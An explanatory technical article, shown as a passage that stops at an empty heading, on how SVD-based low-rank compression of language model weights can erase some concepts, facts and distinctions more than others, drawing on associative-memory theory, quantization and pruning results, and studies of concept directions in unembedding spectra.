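# Why compressing language model weights can damage some concepts far more than others

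## What does low-rank compression remove from a language model?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It stores what it has learned in its weights, often billions of numbers arranged in large rectangular matrices. Storing these matrices takes memory and multiplying them takes time, so engineers look for smaller substitutes that can run on cheaper hardware. Low-rank compression replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner matrices that together hold fewer numbers and give nearly the same results.

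The low-rank substitute is almost never exact, and its errors can affect some concepts more than others. A compressed model can keep most of its average score and still lose a particular fact, skill or behaviour. Common explanations are that compression does the most damage to concepts spread over many directions, or to those in heavily used directions. Testing either explanation requires a clear account of what the compression deletes and what counts as losing a concept.

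### The matrices in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, typically a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

Attention uses four matrices to bring in information from other tokens. The query and key matrices together determine how much each other token counts, the value matrix extracts what those tokens contribute, and the output matrix turns the result back into a vector of the original kind. The MLP works on each token separately. In the older design, one matrix expands the vector, usually to four times its length. A simple non-linear function then transforms it, and another matrix shrinks it back. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has two MLP matrices that expand the vector ("gate"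 and "up") and one that shrinks it ("down").

*A Comprehensive Survey of Compression Algorithms for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the attention and MLP parts of a layer each add their output to their input. The running sum for each token is called the residual stream. The query, key, value and expanding MLP matrices read from it, and the attention output matrix and shrinking MLP matrix write to it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. Low-rank compression can apply to any of these matrices, but it often targets the MLP matrices because they hold most of a layer's weights.

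### Singular value decomposition and truncation

The usual tool for finding the thinner matrices is the singular value decomposition (SVD). It writes any matrix W, with m rows and n columns, as a sum of one-dimensional pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece has an input direction v_i, an output direction u_i and a strength σ_i, which is its singular value. The directions all have length one, the input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. By convention the list runs from the strongest piece to the weakest. The formula is easier to follow when W acts on an input vector x:

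$$Wx = \sum_i \sigma_i (v_i \cdot x)\, u_i$$

Each piece multiplies the component of x along v_i by σ_i and adds the result to the output along u_i. The outputs for all vectors x of length one form an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the half-lengths of its axes.

Low-rank truncation to rank r keeps the r strongest pieces of each matrix and discards the rest, which make up the spectral tail. This shrinks the ellipsoid's shortest axes to zero. The matrix then outputs zero for any input that lies entirely along discarded directions, however much that input mattered, while its output for inputs entirely within the kept directions is unchanged.

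The case for discarding the weakest pieces rests on the Eckart–Young theorem (also called Eckart–Young–Mirsky, after a later extension), by which no matrix of rank r is closer to W than the truncated SVD. *Dobi-SVD* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a low-rank compression method, states the theorem for two measures of distance. The first is the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of the squared differences between entries. For a truncated SVD, that sum equals the sum of the discarded σ_i². The second is the spectral norm, the largest error that any input of length one can produce, which equals the largest discarded singular value.

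Both measures concern only the weights. When a model runs, the error that matters is the error in WX, where X holds the inputs the matrix receives. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (Zhu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) points out that minimizing the error in W does not minimize the error in WX. For example, if a matrix has two pieces, of strengths 10 and 1, dropping the weaker one leaves a squared weight error of 1 out of a total of 101, about 1%. But if real text gives inputs of 0.1 along the strong piece's input direction and 20 along the weak one's, the strong piece contributes 1 to the output and the weak piece contributes 20. The truncation that is best for the weights then removes the larger contribution. Even a small output error doesn't guarantee that the model's answers stay the same, since later layers may amplify or dampen it.

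Wang and colleagues truncated the weights of LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model, to 80% of their original size. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.68 to 20,061, and the model no longer worked. When they used the same ranks to truncate the output of each matrix, taking the directions from the output itself, perplexity rose only to 6.36. Truncating outputs does not shrink the stored weights, so Wang and colleagues need a further step to turn it into a compression method. Still, the comparison shows that a model built from the best rank-r copy of the weights can be unusable. For this reason, most current methods first measure typical inputs on a sample of calibration text.

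### How much storage truncation saves

An m by n matrix truncated to rank r can be stored as an m by r matrix times an r by n matrix, which takes r(m+n) numbers instead of mn. The saving is large when r is small, but there is none unless r is below mn/(m+n), which is half the full rank for a square matrix.

A square matrix of 4096 by 4096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, and each direction that truncation keeps takes 8,192 numbers to store. At r = 2048, the two thin matrices hold exactly as many numbers as the original, so discarding half of the directions saves no space. Shrinking the matrix by 20% requires r of about 1,638, which discards roughly 2,458 of the 4,096 directions, or 60% of them.

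Oblong matrices lose a smaller share of their directions for the same saving. An MLP matrix of 4096 by 16,384 takes less space only when r is below about 3,277, and a 20% saving leaves about 2,621 directions, a loss of 36%. That is still a lot to remove without checking which ones the model needs. *Probing the Pitfalls* (Pletenev, 2024) applied plain SVD to the MLP matrices of the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. A 5% cut lowered the score from 0.456 to 0.296, while guessing would score 0.25.

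### Pruning and quantization

Much of the evidence about individual concepts comes from two other kinds of compression. Pruning sets individual weights to zero, or removes whole units such as neurons, attention heads or layers. Park and colleagues explain that zeroing scattered weights preserves accuracy better than removing whole units, but leaves a sparse matrix that is awkward to store and slow to use. Removing whole units leaves a smaller, dense matrix.

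Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. The simplest version, round-to-nearest, moves each weight to the closest value on a coarse grid. With four bits, the grid has 16 values. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, the grid step is 0.1, so a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3 and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. Engineers can also combine quantization with low-rank compression. Wang and colleagues store part of their thin matrices at half the bits, which lets them keep more directions in the same memory. In one comparison on LLaMA-7B at 80% size, this lowered perplexity from 8.87 to 6.08.

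Truncation deletes some of a matrix's directions and leaves the others exact, while rounding or scattered zeroing generally disturbs all of them to some degree. A finding about which concepts a quantized model loses may therefore also apply to SVD truncation, but it is indirect evidence and needs to be tested.

### What counts as a concept

Researchers who say a model has "lost a concept" may mean a direction inside the model, a feature in a learned dictionary, or an ability to answer questions. They measure each of these with different methods, and the results can differ.

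To find a concept direction for "past tense", a researcher runs the model on past-tense and present-tense sentences and collects its internal vectors, usually from the residual stream. The researcher can then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each coordinate so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The learned weights give the direction. The researcher can also use a difference of means, which needs no training, by averaging the vectors in each group and subtracting one average from the other. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes projecting a new vector onto the direction, where a larger projection indicates that the concept is more strongly present.

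The probe's direction often differs from the difference of means. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a filter, the direction from which the concept is easiest to read, and the difference of means a pattern, the direction in which the vectors move when the concept changes. For example, the vectors might have two coordinates, where the first is the concept (0 or 1) plus some noise and the second is the same noise alone. The difference of means is then (1, 0), because on average only the first coordinate changes with the concept. The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the noise. Removing the second coordinate leaves the difference of means unchanged, but makes the probe less accurate because it can no longer cancel the noise.

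*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, in real models, the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best one for steering, which means changing the model's behaviour by pushing its internal vectors along a direction. The comparison held side effects equal. A successful probe shows that a concept is encoded, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) puts it, but not how it is encoded.

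A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features without requiring the researcher to choose a concept beforehand, as probes and differences of means do. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each internal vector as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction and a firing rate, the share of tokens on which it is active. SAEs are based on superposition, the hypothesis that models store more features than they have dimensions. For example, a plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can fit three at 120 degrees to each other if they are allowed to overlap. This overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

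SAE features make it possible to check many concepts at once. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) used a dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. He ran the original and quantized models on the same text, passed vectors from both through the same SAE, and correlated each feature's activity between the two models. A feature counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9. Duan acknowledges that SAEs differing only in their random starting point can learn substantially different dictionaries, so equating these features with concepts requires caution.

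The simplest test is whether the model can still answer questions, but here too the result depends on the questions. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) asked quantized models to write sentences containing each of 429 rare English words and to define each word. At about 2.6 bits per weight, Granite-4.0-H-1B, a one-billion-weight model, still included "dirge" in every sentence it was asked to write with the word, so a test of word use alone would have found no damage. But when asked to define "dirge", the model replied that it was not a recognised English word, although the original model had defined it correctly.

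In Pletenev's work with plain SVD, a compressed model seems to have kept some information about grammar that it could no longer use. He compressed the MLP matrices of BERT, an older Google model for analysing text, and tested it on CoLA, a set of sentences to mark as grammatically acceptable or not. With a 30% cut, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.035, close to zero correlation with the right answers. Yet probes on the last four layers still scored between 0.60 and 0.68, down from about 0.83 in the uncompressed model. The probes scored between 0.32 and 0.54 on control tasks, which check whether a probe is merely good at learning arbitrary patterns. The evidence is not very strong, because his probes were two-layer networks, which can pick up more than a linear probe can, and at one of the four layers the probe beat the control by only 0.06.

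### How an average hides a loss

Most papers on compression report perplexity first. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) gives the standard formula for a text of T tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

P is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a random choice among eight equally likely tokens.

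Perplexity is calculated from an average over tokens, so a concept's weight in it depends on how often the concept occurs. Suppose that the original model has a perplexity of 8.00 on a test text of 10,000 tokens, and that ten of those tokens depend on one rare concept. The original model gives each of the ten a probability of 0.5. Compression destroys the concept, reducing that probability to 0.001, and leaves everything else unchanged. The average negative logarithm of the token probabilities rises by (10/10,000) × ln 500, or about 0.0062, so perplexity rises by only 0.6%, to 8.05. If compression also made every other token 1% more probable, perplexity would fall to 7.97, and the compressed model would look better than the original.

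Results from quantization make that last case plausible. When Duan rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B to seven bits, perplexity improved by 5.6%, but 18.7% of the active SAE features fell below his survival threshold. None fell below a correlation of 0.5, so they were blurred rather than lost, and Duan's measure does not show whether any answers changed. Singh and colleagues did find changed answers. Perplexity rose by similar amounts in two of their models, 47.6% and 44.7%, but the first lost 43.6% of the rare-word definitions it had got right at full precision, while the second lost only 3.6%.

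Perplexity can also rank compression methods in the wrong order. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compressed Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on financial tasks. The quantization method GPTQ gave better perplexity than AWQ, another quantization method, but worse answers to numerical questions about company reports. With the pruning method Wanda, the model kept much of its skill at classifying financial text but lost most of its ability to answer numerical questions. Averaging over tasks can hide damage just as averaging over tokens can, since compression can preserve a model's average accuracy while degrading individual capabilities, as Wang and Bagci (2026) note in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*.

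The most direct evidence for SVD itself comes from Zhu and colleagues, who split WikiText-2, a standard test set of Wikipedia articles, into blocks of 2,048 tokens and plotted LLaMA-7B's perplexity on each block before and after compression. Perplexity rose by about the same amount on most blocks, but it rose far more on a few that the original model had handled well. Zhu and colleagues conclude that truncation discarded pieces necessary for predicting those passages, which is plausible. But each block involves many concepts, so we can't tell from a spike which one was lost.

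## How can one truncation destroy one concept and spare another?

Truncation deletes whole directions from a matrix, so the damage to a concept depends on how much of it the matrix passes on through those directions. This may explain the spikes that Zhu and colleagues found on a few blocks of text.

### The share of output that survives

Take a concept whose direction among the inputs of a matrix W is c, for example the difference of means between past-tense and present-tense inputs. Because W is linear, its average outputs for the two groups differ by exactly Wc. The SVD splits Wc into terms σ_i(v_i · c)u_i at right angles to one another, so its squared length is the sum of their squared lengths. Truncation to rank k keeps the first k terms, and the share of squared output that survives is

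$$R_k(c) = \frac{\sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2 (v_i \cdot c)^2}{\sum_{i} \sigma_i^2 (v_i \cdot c)^2}$$

Suppose a matrix has singular values 10, 5, 2 and 1, and truncation keeps the first two pieces.

| Concept direction | Squared output before | Squared output after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| v₃ | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| ½(v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) | 32.5 | 31.25 | 96% |

Truncation keeps 96% of the sum of the whole matrix's squared singular values (125 out of 130), the same percentage as in the last row. A concept spread evenly over all the singular directions therefore has exactly the average loss. In a matrix with thousands of columns, a random direction is nearly always spread out in this way, so its loss is close to the average. Concepts that lie mostly along the discarded directions have very large losses.

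The average depends on the singular values. If all four were 5, keeping two pieces would preserve only half of the evenly spread concept.

Some compression methods first measure typical inputs, which changes the order of the pieces, but the same reasoning applies. Zhu and colleagues describe the usual step, whitening, which multiplies W by a matrix computed from the calibration text so that each singular value of the product equals the output error from dropping that piece. Suppose that the inputs in the example vary independently, by typical amounts of 0.1, 1, 1 and 20 along v₁ to v₄. The strengths after whitening are then 1, 5, 2 and 20. Rank-2 truncation now keeps v₄ and v₂, so the concept along v₁, which survived fully before, is lost completely. Any concept that matters in use but hardly appears in the calibration text is at risk of the same loss. In one attention output matrix of LLaMA-7B,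 Zhu and colleagues estimated how much each piece mattered for Wikipedia text and for mathematics problems. The strongest pieces mattered for both, but the weak pieces that mattered for Wikipedia text were different from those that mattered for mathematics.

### Two concepts that become one

A concept can keep almost all of its output and still become indistinguishable from another concept. In the same example, suppose one concept has the direction v₁ + 0.3v₃ and another has v₁ − 0.3v₃. The matrix turns them into 10u₁ + 0.6u₃ and 10u₁ − 0.6u₃. Truncation removes the u₃ terms, which contribute only 0.36 of each squared output of 100.36, so each concept keeps 99.6% of its squared output. But both outputs are now 10u₁, so later layers cannot use this matrix's output to distinguish the two concepts.

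How distinct the two concepts remain after truncation depends on the share of their difference that it retains. Here the difference is 0.6v₃, and truncation retains none of it. If the concepts had differed by the same amount along v₂ instead, they would have been just as similar beforehand, but truncation would have left the distinction intact.

Quantization, which rounds the weights, affects the same pair differently. Suppose it adds an error of length 0.5 to the output for every input of length one. That is 5% of the output along v₁, 25% along v₃ and 50% along v₄, so the weak directions are again damaged most in relative terms. But the difference between the two concepts still produces an output of length 1.2, with an error of about 0.3, so quantization at this level makes the concepts harder to distinguish without erasing the difference, as truncation did.

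Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026), in *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, tested closely related ideas on embeddings, which are vectors that represent words or sentences. They compressed the vectors themselves, not a model's weights, using principal component analysis (PCA), which is an SVD of the vectors after subtracting their mean. For 1,500 words from a set of 200-dimensional embeddings, they compared each word's ten nearest neighbours before and after a cut to 32 dimensions. On average, only 26% of the neighbours stayed the same, but this varied widely between words, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points.

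The best predictor of how many neighbours a word lost in that set was the share of its squared length inside the kept directions, a measure closely related to R_k. Its partial correlation with neighbour survival was 0.57, after controlling for word frequency and several other measures. In the newer sentence-embedding models, the best or joint-best predictor was how clearly an item's nearest neighbours stood out from the next nearest, with partial correlations from 0.24 to 0.38. This fits the example above, where closeness to a competitor matters as well as retained length. Some of the damage is probably not specific to truncation. When Loganathan and colleagues added random noise of matching severity, items in sparse neighbourhoods also lost more neighbours, although the link was weaker than under truncation.

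### What "distributed" can mean

The claim that distributed concepts suffer most is hard to test because "distributed" has at least three meanings, with different consequences.

A concept's direction can be spread over many singular directions of one matrix. Truncating that matrix makes such a concept lose about the average amount, which is less than concepts in the spectral tail lose.

A concept can also share its large components with other concepts and differ from them only by a weak pattern in the tail of small singular values. Truncation can then remove everything that distinguishes the concept while R_k stays near 100%. The tail does seem to hold something useful. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) reports that, in the MLP's expanding and shrinking matrices, removing the weakest tenth of the singular values did more harm than removing some of the stronger tenths, though removing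 the strongest tenth did the most.

A concept can also depend on many matrices applied in sequence through the model's layers. If each of 20 matrices passes on 95% of the concept's signal, about 36% (0.95²⁰) is left at the end. If each passes on 99%, about 82% is left. Small differences in retention per matrix could therefore compound into large differences in how much of each concept survives.

This calculation exaggerates the effect, because the residual stream also carries signals past each layer unchanged. Suppose a signal of 1 is already in the stream and each of 20 layers adds 0.05 to it, for a total of 2. If truncation removes 5% of every addition, the total is 1.95, a loss of only 2.5%. Real models fall between the two calculations. The loss is closer to the first for a concept that each layer must compute from the previous layer's result, and closer to the second for a concept that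 an early layer writes to the stream and a late layer reads.

*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2026) gives an extreme case of damage from truncating many matrices. Xu trained small transformers, with 0.3 to 2.2 million weights, on three kinds of arithmetic modulo 97, then simultaneously truncated the change that training had made to each matrix in the transformer layers. Xu reports that at rank 50 the changes kept about 88% of their squared size, but accuracy was at chance, around 1%. At rank 64, the smallest model's accuracy ranged from 67% down to 3.5%, depending on how strongly training had penalised large weights, although the spectra had nearly the same shape. Retained size was therefore a poor predictor of accuracy.

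Xu attributes the failure to coordination between matrices. The evidence is that five directions taken from the path of training, each a joint change to all the matrices, restored 93% to 99% of the original accuracy. A solution can therefore be simple when measured across the whole model even if no single matrix has directions that can be removed. But Xu truncated every matrix together, so the collapse could have come either from damage accumulating from matrix to matrix or from the loss of vital tail directions in just one. Truncating one matrix at a time would help to separate the two explanations. Xu's modular arithmetic tasks also differ from language because they have no rare facts and no partial credit.

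### Facts as associations in a matrix

The formula for R_k does not say which concepts end up in the tail. For that, theorists use a simple model of factual recall, the linear associative memory. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) illustrates it with countries and their capitals. Each country has an input vector x_j, its key, and each capital has an output vector y_j, its value. The memory is the matrix

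$$W = \sum_j a_j\, y_j x_j^{\top}$$

where a_j is the strength of fact j. To recall a capital, multiply W by the country's key and choose the value that best matches the result. If the keys have length one, the result for country k is

$$W x_k = a_k y_k + \sum_{j \ne k} a_j (x_j \cdot x_k)\, y_j$$

The first term is the right answer. The sum after it is crosstalk, the interference from every other fact whose key overlaps with this one.

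The model leaves out most of a transformer, including the non-linear step in the MLP, but it is still a reasonable starting point. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which the attention value and output matrices and the MLP behaved approximately like associative memories.

In the simplest case, the keys are orthonormal (each has length one and is at right angles to the others), and so are the values. There is then no crosstalk, and the sum that defines W is already its SVD, with the strengths as singular values. Suppose that France, Japan, Bhutan and Tuvalu have strengths 10, 5, 2 and 1. The full matrix gives the right capital for all four, even Tuvalu with its score of 1, because the wrong capitals all score zero. Truncation removes the weakest facts first and removes them completely, so at rank 2 the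 results for France and Japan are unchanged, while Bhutan and Tuvalu return zero.

For this to mean that rare facts go first, strength must grow with frequency. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, worked out how it does so under ordinary gradient training. Each time a fact appears, a training step adds a multiple of its yxᵀ to the matrix. The multiple shrinks as the memory becomes surer of the right answer. With step size γ and M possible answers, each appearance changes a fact's strength approximately by

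$$a \;\rightarrow\; a + \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{a}/M}$$

With γ = 1 and M = 100, a fact reaches a strength of about 1 if it appears once, 6.2 if it appears ten times, and about 9 if it appears a hundred times. Strength rises with frequency but soon levels off, and a truncation that spares the fact seen ten times may remove the fact seen once. Cabannes and colleagues compared the approximation with real training of small memories and found that it worked when there were as many dimensions as facts, but not when 100 facts shared 10 dimensions.

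The link between frequency and strength also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Muon, a recent optimizer, sets all the singular values of each update to the same size, so in the orthonormal model it strengthens rare and common facts at almost the same rate. Wang and colleagues used Muon and Adam, the standard optimizer, to train a 160-million-weight model on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, a few of whom appeared very often and most rarely. The two optimizers did equally well on the frequent people, but Muon did much better on the rare ones. In a separate comparison on ordinary text, Muon produced weight matrices with flatter spectra.

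That study did not compress the models, but its results suggest that truncation would be less likely to remove rare facts first in a model trained with Muon. They also suggest that such a model would have fewer weak components that could be removed with little damage. If the four countries all had strengths near 5, truncation to rank 2 would delete two capitals, and how common they were would have little effect on which two.

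### More facts than dimensions

At most d keys can be at right angles to each other in d dimensions, so an orthonormal memory of width 4,096 can hold at most 4,096 facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a memory whose keys and values point in random directions can hold far more, up to the order of d² facts, ignoring logarithmic factors. Such a memory stores its facts in superposition.

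Superposition works because crosstalk mostly cancels out. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for d = 4,096. If a memory stores 100,000 facts at strength 1, the right answer scores about 1, while a typical wrong answer scores about 0.08 above or below zero. The highest wrong score is only about 0.37, so the memory answers correctly even though it holds about 24 times as many facts as dimensions.

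Some evidence suggests that keys in real models are spread out like this. In the Muon study, Wang and colleagues extracted vectors for 3,000 facts from the MLPs of Llama 3 8B and found that the average angles between them were near 90 degrees. They took this as support for treating facts as independent. This is weaker support than it seems, because random vectors also meet at nearly 90 degrees and an average can hide a few facts whose vectors are very close to others.

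In a crowded memory, each singular direction mixes many facts, so truncation no longer deletes facts one by one. If all the facts have equal strength, the average score of the right answers falls by exactly the share of the squared singular values that truncation discards. In the example above, discarding 10% lowers that average from 1 to 0.9, still far above the best wrong answer. If the keys are also random, all the right answers' scores fall by roughly the same amount, and the memory may still return every right answer. Superposition makes the loss uneven only when the facts differ in strength or in how much they overlap.

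Two facts are enough to show both effects. Suppose the keys for Nigeria and Niger overlap by 0.4, and the values for their capitals, Abuja and Niamey, are at right angles. If both facts have strength 1, each country's own capital scores 1 and the other capital scores 0.4. The strong singular piece holds what the two facts have in common, and the weak piece holds the difference. Truncation to rank 1 removes the weak piece, so both capitals score 0.7 for both countries and the scores no longer show which capital belongs to which country.

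Now suppose that Nigeria is the more common fact, with strength 2:

| Question | Abuja, before | Niamey, before | Abuja, after | Niamey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.98 | 0.49 |
| Niger | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

Truncation keeps 84% of the sum of the squared singular values and hardly affects Nigeria. For Niger, the right answer loses three quarters of its score, while the wrong answer gains. Deleting the weak piece has added crosstalk, so the memory now confidently gives the rarer country, Niger, the capital of its more common neighbour, Nigeria, instead of returning a blank as the orthonormal memory did for a lost fact.

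Cabannes and colleagues derived a condition for recall in a large memory with random keys. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a fact can be recalled despite crosstalk if d times its squared strength exceeds the sum of the squared strengths of all the facts that share a competing answer. If d is 100 and 400 facts of strength 1 share a competing answer, a fact needs a strength of roughly 2. Facts below this threshold fail even before compression. Those just above it are the most vulnerable, because a loss that leaves common facts recallable may bring these weaker facts below the threshold.

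*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) uses a similar threshold to explain why larger models recall more facts. A concept's signal grows with its frequency, and the model recalls the concept only if the signal exceeds the interference. Frequency falls as a power of a concept's frequency rank, so the model recalls every concept down to a cut-off rank and none below it. If the signal is inversely proportional to this rank, the cut-off rank grows as the square root of the model's effective capacity. Halving that capacity would then make the model lose the rarest 29% of the concepts it used to recall. The theory compares models of different sizes, so applying it to one model before and after truncation is an extrapolation.

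Lowering a matrix's rank also reduces the total number of facts it can store. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) gives the exact limit for a full d × d matrix as d² = 2n log n, where n is the number of facts and d is very large. For d = 4,096, the limit is about 630,000 facts. In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) extended the calculation to matrices of limited rank. In their formula, capacity, measured as n log n, is proportional to the sum of the squared singular values that remain when only the strongest directions of an ideal spectrum are kept. A matrix with half the full rank keeps about 90% of the capacity, and one with a quarter of the full rank keeps about 62%. They proved that matrices of these ranks can store at least this much, but they proved that no more is possible only for a simplified problem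 in which each fact competes with its own separate set of wrong answers.

These figures describe the best possible memory at a given rank, and truncating a finished memory does more damage. Giorlandino and colleagues found that the best full-rank memory raises each right answer only just above the highest wrong answer, leaving little answer margin. If a model had filled its matrices this tightly, even a small, uniform loss could make many facts fail together, including common ones. A plain sum of equally strong pairs has more varied scores and reaches only a quarter of the maximum capacity. Near its limit, some facts are closer to failure than others because their keys happen to overlap badly.

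Rounding damages these memories less than truncation does. Nichani and colleagues proved that the plain sum still recalls its facts when quantized to very few bits per weight. Evidence from quantized models may therefore understate how abruptly truncation can remove a fact, or miss losses that only truncation causes.

### What the rival accounts predict

Truncation could damage concepts unevenly for three reasons. Rare concepts may be lost first because training represents them only weakly. Concepts whose directions are close to those of other concepts may be lost first because they are easier to confuse. Or truncation may first remove distinctions that lie in the spectral tail, however common the concepts are.

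Truncation keeps directions that carry large outputs on ordinary text, because they have high whitened singular values. This conflicts with a literal reading of the claim that heavily used directions suffer most. The crowding account is the most defensible version of that claim. It holds that a concept can suffer if it shares a heavily used direction with many others and depends on a weaker one to distinguish it from them. Older theory on a different kind of memory network also suggests that heavy use is not harmful in itself. In the simulations of *Uninformative memories will prevail* (2007), thinning out the connections, which resembles pruning, destroyed the most informative memories first. Units that were active in some memories and inactive in others used up the network's capacity, while units active in nearly every memory, or in none, added almost nothing to the load.

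Truncation does not always damage rare concepts first. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) trained a small transformer in which the tendency to predict a common filler word occupied a single direction of a value matrix, and low-rank truncation could remove that tendency while keeping the correct answer. A concept's frequency in the training text is therefore only a rough guide to its place in the spectrum.

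| Account | What truncation should damage first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare first | Facts that appeared seldom in training | Rare and common facts survive equally well when their keys are equally crowded |
| Shared directions first | Concepts that overlap with many others, which the model then confuses with their neighbours | Crowded and isolated concepts of the same frequency suffer equally |
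| Tail-coded distinctions first | Pairs of concepts whose difference lies in the discarded directions | The retained share of the difference does not predict which pairs the model confuses |

All three accounts can be true of the same fact. In the example, Niger is the rarer country, its key overlaps with a stronger one, and the weak singular piece carries most of what distinguishes it from Nigeria. A finding that compressed models lose rare facts would therefore fit any of the three. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would also need to compare facts of equal frequency or measure where the lost distinctions lay.

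## Do concepts lie in the directions that truncation discards?

Whether truncation erases the differences between concepts in real models depends on which directions those differences lie in and how much the models rely on them. The clearest evidence comes from the unembedding matrix, because no later layer can correct or amplify its errors.

### Concept directions and the unembedding spectrum

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, measured where 27 concept directions lie in 17 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They set out to test whether the geometry of the unembedding matrix helps transfer concept directions from one language to another. They found no sign that it does, but noticed that the concept directions tended to fall in the tail.

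Each concept came from a set of word pairs, such as verbs and their past tenses, countries and their capitals, or English words and their French translations. Acharya and colleagues fed each word to the model on its own, took its vector from the residual stream after the final layer, and averaged the differences within the pairs. They compared the result with the eigenvectors of the matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{w} \gamma(w)\,\gamma(w)^{\top} + \varepsilon I$$

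Here γ(w) is the row of the unembedding matrix for token w, the sum runs over the N tokens of one language, and ε is a small constant. The eigenvectors v_i are the input singular directions of the matrix formed by those N rows. Each eigenvalue λ_i equals the corresponding squared singular value divided by N, plus ε. Plain truncation would therefore discard the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues first.

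Two running totals over the k strongest eigenvectors describe where a concept direction c lies:

$$C(k) = \sum_{i \le k} \frac{(v_i \cdot c)^2}{\lVert c \rVert^2}, \qquad V(k) = \frac{\sum_{i \le k} \lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

C(k) is the share of the concept's squared length in those k directions, and V(k) is their share of the matrix's total variance. The spectral centre of mass is the value of V(k) at which C(k) reaches one half. If this value is close to 1, about half of the concept's squared length lies in directions that together hold almost none of the variance. The Gini deviation is the signed area between the curve of C against V and the diagonal. It is negative when the curve runs below the diagonal, and it cannot go below −0.5.

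Both numbers need a baseline, because a direction can score high on centre of mass and have a negative Gini deviation without favouring the tail. The singular values 10, 5, 2 and 1 from the earlier example have squares of 100, 25, 4 and 1, so V(k), ignoring ε, rises from 77% to 96%, 99% and then 100%. A direction spread evenly over all four pieces reaches half its squared length at the second piece, so its centre of mass is 0.96. Its Gini deviation is about −0.31.

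Across the 17 models, concept directions had an average centre of mass of 0.926, compared with 0.758 for random directions. Their mean Gini deviation was −0.282, but random directions also score below zero, so the effect is weaker than that number suggests. In the nine Qwen models (an open family from Alibaba), concept directions averaged −0.31 and random directions −0.18.

| Model | Centre of mass, concepts | Centre of mass, random directions |
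|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.000 | 0.735 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.996 | 0.790 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.927 | 0.849 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.908 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.620 | 0.736 |

Concepts lay clearly further into the tail than random directions did in 14 of the 17 models. The two Llama 3.2 models showed almost no difference. In OLMoE, which uses only some of its weights for each token, concepts lay closer to the strong end than random directions did.

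Taking a difference of means could create this pattern artificially, because any two words probably share large components along the strong directions, and subtraction cancels what they share. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement without subtraction. Using the directions of SAE features that responded to each concept, they found Gini deviations of about −0.24 in Gemma-2-2B, −0.28 in Gemma-2-9B and −0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B. Using linear probes, they found −0.167 in Llama-3.2-3B and −0.185 in Qwen2.5-3B.

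These values are all negative, but random directions in Qwen2.5-3B score −0.175, so its probe directions favour the tail barely more than random ones do. Random directions in Gemma-2-2B have nearly the same centre of mass as those in Qwen2.5-14B, whose random Gini deviation is −0.207, so the baseline for Gemma's SAE features is probably similar. The checks make it unlikely that concepts lie mainly in the strongest directions, but they give much weaker support for the claim that concepts gather in the tail.

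Acharya and colleagues showed where concept directions lie, but they compressed none of these models, so their results don't show what truncation does to those directions. The results also can't explain why truncation would destroy one concept and spare another, because verb forms, word meanings, other grammatical contrasts and language pairs all lay in the tail to about the same degree. The only significant difference between these categories was between grammatical contrasts and language pairs.

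### What the model writes and what the unembedding reads

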